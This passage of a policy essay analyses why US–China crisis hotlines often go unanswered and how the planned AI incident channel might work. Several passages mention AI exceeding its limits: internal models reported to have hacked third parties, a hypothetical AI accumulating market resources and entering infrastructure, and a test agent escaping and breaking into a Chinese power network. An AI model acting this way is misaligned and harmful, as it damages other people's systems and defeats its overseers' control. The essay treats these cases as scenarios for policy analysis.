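The need for approval from the top explains the delay in both cases. Milley's call took eight days to arrange, while Austin wanted an answer within hours of the shootdown. But by 9 February the Chinese government had agreed on a public position and used it to defend the refusal, so its leaders had had time to decide and had chosen not to talk.

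Differences in power alone cannot explain the contrast between 2020 and 2023, because China was the weaker side in both years. Schelling's point about fear explains it better. A government that fears an attack is eager to hear that none is coming, and it gives away no secrets by listening to a reassurance. China feared an attack in 2020 but had no obvious reason to in 2023. Freeman and McFarland draw a similar lesson, that the two countries may disagree about what counts as a real crisis.

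The idea that China uses uncertainty as leverage also predicts both outcomes, because the uncertain side was China in 2020 and the United States in 2023. China lost nothing by listening in 2020, though it is not clear what it gained from American uncertainty in 2023. Green's stronger claim, that the PLA "has never been interested in these channels", is wrong, because the PLA itself asked for the January 2021 call.

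The most likely explanation is that China answers when it wants to learn about a danger to itself, and does not answer when it has a grievance or would have to explain its own conduct. The failed calls during Pelosi's visit fit this explanation, since China was angry and already knew what the Americans were doing. Two main cases cannot prove it, because they also differed in who was calling and how long the call took to arrange, and patterns are easy to find afterwards. A single refusal when China clearly feared an attack would be strong evidence against it.

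If fear is what gets a hotline used, the DTL may become more like the Moscow hotline only after both countries have had a bad scare. Green told The Christian Science Monitor that even non-cynics worry it might take another Cuban missile crisis. Freeman and McFarland say that waiting for one is too great a risk for either side.

### Proposed repairs

Ruhl would add a text line. Writing suits a system in which officials must consult before they answer, and a text-only link would be easier to protect against wartime damage. The receiving side could also acknowledge a message without formally replying. Freeman and McFarland like this feature because it would let a lower-level official give some reassurance without committing the government to anything.

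A text link would mainly help by letting the sender deliver a message without the other side's consent. Austin could have delivered his explanation to Wei even though Wei did not want to talk. But an acknowledgment shows only that a message has arrived. The Chinese crew that took the American drone in 2016 acknowledged the radio messages and then ignored them. Text would do little for an American who needs an answer, for instance about what a Chinese ship will do next.

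Much of the case for a hardened hotline is that it might keep a limited nuclear war from escalating. Ruhl assumes, for illustration, a 1 percent chance of nuclear war each year and a 20 percent chance that such a war escalates and kills a billion people instead of a million. If a hardened hotline cut the chance of escalation to 19.98 percent, it would save about 2,000 lives a year on average (0.01 × 0.0002 × 1 billion). Ruhl admits to not knowing whether hotlines reduce escalation at all, and therefore recommends finding out why China does not pick up before paying for better equipment. In *Beijing is unavailable to take your call* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2024), Ruhl again calls for shared norms alongside a faster and tougher link.

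Chen wants American officials to save the hotline for true emergencies, so that Beijing comes to see it as a last resort and not as what he calls a "get-out-of-jail-free card". The Soviets wanted similar restraint during the Cold War and asked the Carter administration not to send routine messages over the Moscow hotline. Chen's model is the January 2021 call, which he describes as Milley contacting Li after the attack on the US Capitol, but the PLA had requested it on 31 December, six days before the attack. The call shows that China will use the line when it is worried, but not that American restraint would make Beijing answer more often.

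There is no sign that Wei refused the call in 2023 because the Americans had called too often. Reserving the line for true emergencies would also require the two governments to agree on what counts as one. Zhang Tuosheng instead recommends more calls, both before and during a crisis. He is probably right, because officials who seldom use a procedure will be slow with it when they need it.

Freeman and McFarland have more confidence in contacts so low-profile that suspending them would achieve little. Their model is the talks that the United States and China held from the 1950s until Henry Kissinger visited China in 1971, although neither country recognized the other. The meetings were reportedly little better than organized shouting, yet Freeman and McFarland say they are credited with lowering the risk of war at several points. They also propose a nonpartisan American coordinator who would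 stay in the job when presidents change, and more support for Track 2 talks of the kind that helped in 2020.

Such contacts could well survive a political freeze, but they would be slow, and a retired general cannot promise what his government will do. A coordinator would still need someone in Beijing with permission to answer. The channels are also less durable than they look, and both China and the United States have damaged them. According to Wu, the Pentagon stopped supporting semi-official nuclear dialogues in 2019. Freeman and McFarland used to work at the US Institute of Peace, which supported such exchanges until it was closed.

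In *China-US Maritime Crisis Management*, Hu proposes that the two militaries first practice crisis management on the high seas, where sovereignty is not in dispute, and set up links between fleets and theater commands. These would connect commanders directly, as the DTL call of September 2024 did. The weakness is that most encounters, by his own figures, happen close to China, and he would postpone work in those waters until the two sides had built enough trust elsewhere.

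## How proposals for a US–China AI hotline use the precedent

Most people who propose an AI hotline accept that China has ignored the existing lines, but they draw different lessons. Some want both governments to practice using hotlines, others want to change who is at each end, and a few doubt that another channel will help much.

### Lessons drawn from the DTL

Ruhl (2024) argued for a hotline in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, more than two years before the governments agreed to one. It would cover civilian and military AI, and could be a new line or an explicit agreement to discuss AI incidents on existing ones, including the DTL. Ruhl also proposed an agreement on AI accidents modeled on the 1971 US–Soviet accidents agreement, perhaps with advance notice of major training runs and new AI-enabled military systems.

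Ruhl warns that setting up the line would not be enough, because "both parties will actually have to use it". Ruhl sees China's silence over the balloon as an even stronger reason to work on hotlines and build a shared habit of using them. This is reasonable, but Ruhl also says that the Cuban missile crisis created the habit between Washington and Moscow, and does not explain what could create it without such a crisis.

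Two of Ruhl's scenarios show how much a hotline's chance of working depends on the type of incident. In one, an American drone loses contact with its swarm in the South China Sea, and the US military wants to tell the PLA that whatever the drone does is unintended. That looks much like the incidents after which China did not answer. In the other, an AI built in a third country starts accumulating resources on stock markets and trying to get into critical infrastructure. A hotline seems much more likely to work there, because neither government would have caused the problem and both would want information.

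Karson and Koh, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), propose a more detailed design. They wrote after Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to hold talks on AI. They argue that the existing lines are too slow for AI incidents, lack technical experts and agreed procedures, and are too exposed to politics. Their channel would be voluntary and carry only technical facts, and the two sides would maintain it through regular exchanges outside emergencies. It would cover malfunctions, loss of control, misuse or theft by non-state actors, and unintended effects across borders, while other channels would handle clearly hostile acts by a state.

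One proposal would give the hotline to civilian agencies, on the grounds that military institutions are especially likely to break off contact for political reasons. The State Department could run the American end with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's main contact with AI developers. The Chinese foreign ministry could run the other end with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's lead AI regulator.

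Karson and Koh think China might demand concessions for taking part, and that the best protection against this is for both countries to feel roughly equally endangered. They find some signs that both do. Officials in Washington and Chinese experts both worried about Anthropic's Mythos model, which the company withheld from the public after the model found unknown software vulnerabilities. China's 2025 emergency plan also lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics.

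*Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, a related IAPS proposal by Godek and Elmgren, starts from the MMCA (Elmgren and the Karson of Karson and Koh are the same person). It recommends a standing dialogue in which officials and industry representatives would agree on definitions, share information routinely, write notification procedures and review incidents afterwards. It also proposes adapting the DTL for military AI "in the physical world". The two IAPS proposals are compatible if diplomats handle incidents such as a hacked power grid and the defense ministries handle incidents such as a stray drone.

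*The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (Center for American Progress, 2026) makes an "AI red phone" the first of its five requests for the September talks. It concedes the "mixed history" of such lines but draws no lesson from it about design. Its second request is for the two governments to define a "genuine security threat" from AI, a phrase from a Chinese state television commentary. This would help more, because the DTL's crisis procedure lacks such a definition.

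Two publications from the Institute for Security and Technology, an American nonprofit, suggest different conclusions. The title of one, *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), comes close to Ruhl's lesson. The other, *Managing Strategic Risk with China* (Helvey, 2026), argues that talks on reducing risk keep stalling because the two governments fundamentally disagree about common goals, not because they lack channels. The balloon episode supports Helvey's argument, since the line worked but Wei refused the call.

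In July 2026, MacCarthy and Schonander wrote in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* that a crisis mechanism was more than anyone could reasonably hope for at that stage. They preferred regular exchanges between technical experts, perhaps with a promise to get in touch when something urgent happened. They cited the May 2024 AI talks in Geneva, where the discussion drifted into politics and trade because Washington sent technical experts and Beijing sent political and foreign policy officials. About ten weeks after they wrote, the two governments agreed to an incident channel. MacCarthy and Schonander were too pessimistic about an agreement, though a working mechanism may still prove too much to hope for.

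### The agreement of September 2026

On 19 May, China's foreign ministry confirmed the plan for government talks, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). An analysis from Fudan University, citing Reuters, noted that the two countries' trade negotiators were mainly coordinating AI issues. They were still doing so on 20 September, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in Manhattan and proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to affect national security. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Americans kept export controls on AI chips out of the talks, although these were the issue Beijing had most consistently wanted to reopen.

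The two governments announced the result at the end of Xi's state visit of 23 to 25 September. The Chinese version is one sentence in the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026): the countries "agree to establish a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". The White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), describes a channel for "SI incidents", as quoted in Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026).

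SI stands for "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI. The White House said both sides had agreed to use the term, but the Chinese ministry's English text uses "AI" throughout. The difference is probably harmless as long as both governments mean the same technology. The two texts also differ slightly on the wider AI dialogue. The White House said the countries had established it and would hold the next exchange by November, while the Chinese ministry said they had agreed to establish it and would hold the exchange in November.

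The gaps that the fact sheet and the Chinese list share are more serious. The fact sheet does not define an incident, as Stan points out, and neither does the Chinese list. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) adds that it is unclear what kind of notification each side would give. The Chinese ministry does not name an agency to run the AI channel. It mentions the planned military memorandum on crisis communication in a separate paragraph, which suggests that the channel does not belong to the armed forces.

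Bessent discussed the channel again in a speech in New York on 10 November. According to ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he described a direct line for warnings about serious incidents as already agreed between Washington and Beijing. Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026), which draws on the Treasury's text, lists the channel among things the two sides expected to do. The accounts are compatible if the governments had agreed on the channel but not yet opened it. In the second account, each country would promptly report incidents "involving its models", so the government whose models were involved would have to speak first.

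Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), quotes Xi's call for more communication on AI safety risks and mentions an action plan for the overall relationship, but doesn't mention the incident channel. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent said the next day that the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military action. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported a broader agreement on "minimum guardrails", a phrase that neither Xinhua nor AsiaOne used.

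As of early December, neither government had announced what would trigger a message, which offices would send and receive it, or how fast the other side should respond. They may have settled some of this in private. On the eve of the Shenzhen meeting, Al-Sayed (2026), in *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks*, still described the channel as yet to be established, and discussed the nuclear risk reduction centers, with their permanent staff, as a possible model. With the DTL, too, the agreement came first, and the annex on crisis calls followed seven years later. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

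### An AI accident compared with a balloon

An AI system that nobody controls could endanger both countries, whereas the balloon did not threaten China. If China answers when it wants to learn about a danger to itself, it has good reason to read American messages about AI. The Center for American Progress thinks Beijing probably worries most about an American company rushing out a new model, because Beijing believes it has its own companies under control. That fear has some basis, since OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed in July 2026 that internal models had hacked third parties.

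The precedent is less encouraging about accidents with Chinese AI, since China has been slow to talk when it would have to explain its own conduct. Washington also has a reason to stay silent, because admitting to an accident would support Beijing's argument, made in the state television commentary, that the United States should investigate its own companies before asking China to accept rules. Either government might wait until it was certain of the facts, or hope that the other never found out. The AI channel could therefore fail without either side sending a message, which would be harder to notice than the well-known failures of the DTL, in which one side tried to talk and the other did not respond.

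Even a prompt and honest message might not convince the other side. A break-in by a malfunctioning AI agent can look just like a deliberate attack, and a real attacker could also claim that an attack was an accident. The United States did not believe China's innocent explanation for its balloon in 2023. A notification of an AI incident would need details that the recipient could check for itself.

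### Civilian hosts and routine meetings

Karson and Koh's advice to use civilian agencies has weaker support in the record than they suggest. By their own account, calls on the presidential line, which belonged to neither military, went unanswered in 1999 and 2001. The 2001 case particularly undercuts their advice because the Chinese foreign ministry, which they propose as a host, took about half a day to respond to Ambassador Prueher.

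The balloon episode offers some support for proposals to have civilians host the hotline, because diplomats kept talking while Wei refused Austin's call. Civilian hosts may therefore have a modest advantage during a crisis, though having someone on duty on Sundays might matter as much.

The US–China cybercrime hotline is closer in subject to an AI hotline. Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed on it in September 2015 so that officials could escalate problems with requests for help in investigating computer crime. The hotline was part of talks run by civilian law enforcement and security agencies, and those talks lapsed after 2017. There is no well-known case of either government relying on the hotline in a serious dispute. It therefore provides little evidence about whether a civilian line would work in a crisis, though the lapse of those talks suggests that such arrangements can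 fade when administrations change.

Economic officials are negotiating the AI channel, but none of these proposals would put them in charge of it. The Fudan analysis counts their frequent meetings as an advantage. But a channel under their control could get caught up in disputes about trade and chips. The US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the chip dispute remained unresolved.

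Godek and Elmgren conclude from the MMCA that Washington and Beijing can sustain a dialogue if it is regular, narrow and useful to both. Over the long run they are right, since officers were still meeting under the agreement in November 2026, nearly 29 years after it was signed. But regular meetings did not keep the dialogue open when relations were at their worst. China called off the MMCA meetings in August 2022 in response to Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, and the two sides did not resume them until April 2024.

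Routine exchanges would still be worth having, because officials would learn the procedures and the two sides could argue about definitions before an emergency. But scheduled meetings are easy to cancel in protest. Karson and Koh want both governments to formally recognize their proposed channel to secure money and staff, which would make it a more visible target. Freeman and McFarland instead prefer contacts too obscure to be worth suspending. An AI channel probably needs some formal status, because a technical desk cannot run around the clock without a budget, but its routine exchanges don't need publicity.

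### A hypothetical break-in

Suppose an American company is testing an AI agent, and the agent breaks into a Chinese power company's network. Engineers in China see an intrusion from American servers and do not know who is behind it. The table shows how the message would travel by both routes. The incident and timings are invented, except for the DTL deadlines, which come from the 2015 annex.

| Hours after the break-in | Through the DTL | Through the IAPS design |
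|---|---|---|
| 4 | The developer notices and stops the agent | The same |
| 8 | The developer tells the US government | The same |
| 10 | The Pentagon requests a call in writing and gives the reason | The State Department sends a technical notice prepared with CAISI |
| 11 | The Chinese defense ministry consults its superiors | The foreign ministry passes the notice to the cyberspace regulator, which warns the power company |
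| 34 | The Chinese reply is due, yes or no | The two sides have exchanged further details, if Beijing allows it |
| 58 | The call should have taken place | The two sides may still be exchanging updates |

The delay on the DTL would come from waiting for a reply, because the 48-hour notice that Karson and Koh object to does not apply in a crisis. The request has to include the reason for the call. If the Pentagon wrote plainly that an American AI agent had escaped from a test and entered the network, Chinese officials would know the main fact at hour 10, even if the defense minister never took the call. But the message would go to a military office that does not run power companies, and because it came from the American military, it might make an attack seem more likely.

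The IAPS design would be faster because the Americans could send the facts without waiting for anyone in Beijing to accept a call. The notice could list the addresses the agent used, the machines it entered and the time it stopped. Chinese engineers could compare these details with their own logs and block anything still active. A match would be better evidence that the break-in was an accident than a minister's general assurance, though it would not be proof.

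Neither route would shorten the first eight hours, which depend on the developer. Hale (2026) writes in *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* that American guidance on incidents during the training and testing of AI agents is voluntary. In November, the US standards agency, NIST, still listed clearer responsibilities among developers, deployers and users as future work in its *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026). Karson and Koh acknowledge that domestic reporting is underdeveloped in both countries but would start on the channel anyway because AI risks are growing quickly.

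A harder problem is that Karson and Koh's channel excludes clearly hostile acts by a state, and in the first hours Beijing would not know whether the incident was one. If Chinese leaders suspected an attack, they could decide that the channel didn't cover it and tell their technical staff not to reply. Karson and Koh hope that the cyberspace regulator can bring in technical experts before a message goes up the political chain. That is plausible for receiving a warning but less so for answering one, given how reluctant Chinese officials have been to speak before their leaders decide on a response.

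If the roles were reversed and a Chinese company's agent broke into an American water utility, notification would depend on China reporting its own failure, which a voluntary scheme would not require. The Americans could ask about the intrusion by either route, but the DTL's record suggests they might wait a long time for an answer. The IAPS design would help mainly if a Chinese engineer had permission to confirm a few facts without admitting fault.

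### The Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, the US military nearly intercepted a Chinese ship because of a false intelligence report prepared with the help of AI, according to CNN (Lillis and Cohen, 2026, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*). According to the intelligence report, the ship, then in the Middle East, was carrying components of a nuclear weapons program. American forces prepared to intercept it, but officials discovered the error shortly before the planned operation (Mehta, 2026, *US Military Nearly Intercepted Chinese Ship After AI-Generated Intelligence Error*). *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (The Straits Times, 2026) notes that CNN relied on four anonymous sources and that an analyst had misidentified the cargo. It is therefore unclear how much of the error came from the AI.

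No US–China channel is known to have played a part. The Americans had little reason to use one beforehand, since a call about the cargo would have warned the people they suspected. A channel would have mattered if they had boarded the ship and found nothing. They would then have had to explain themselves to an aggrieved China, as Austin tried to after the US shot down the balloon. China might well have refused to listen.

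The case also probably would not count as an AI incident under Karson and Koh's definition, which requires an AI failure to endanger life or property and call for an urgent, large-scale response, because the danger came from what commanders planned to do with a bad report. Godek and Elmgren's division of labor implies that the DTL would have been the more natural line to use. The Shenzhen understanding about human involvement would not have prevented the scare either, since people were already involved in preparing the report and planning the operation.
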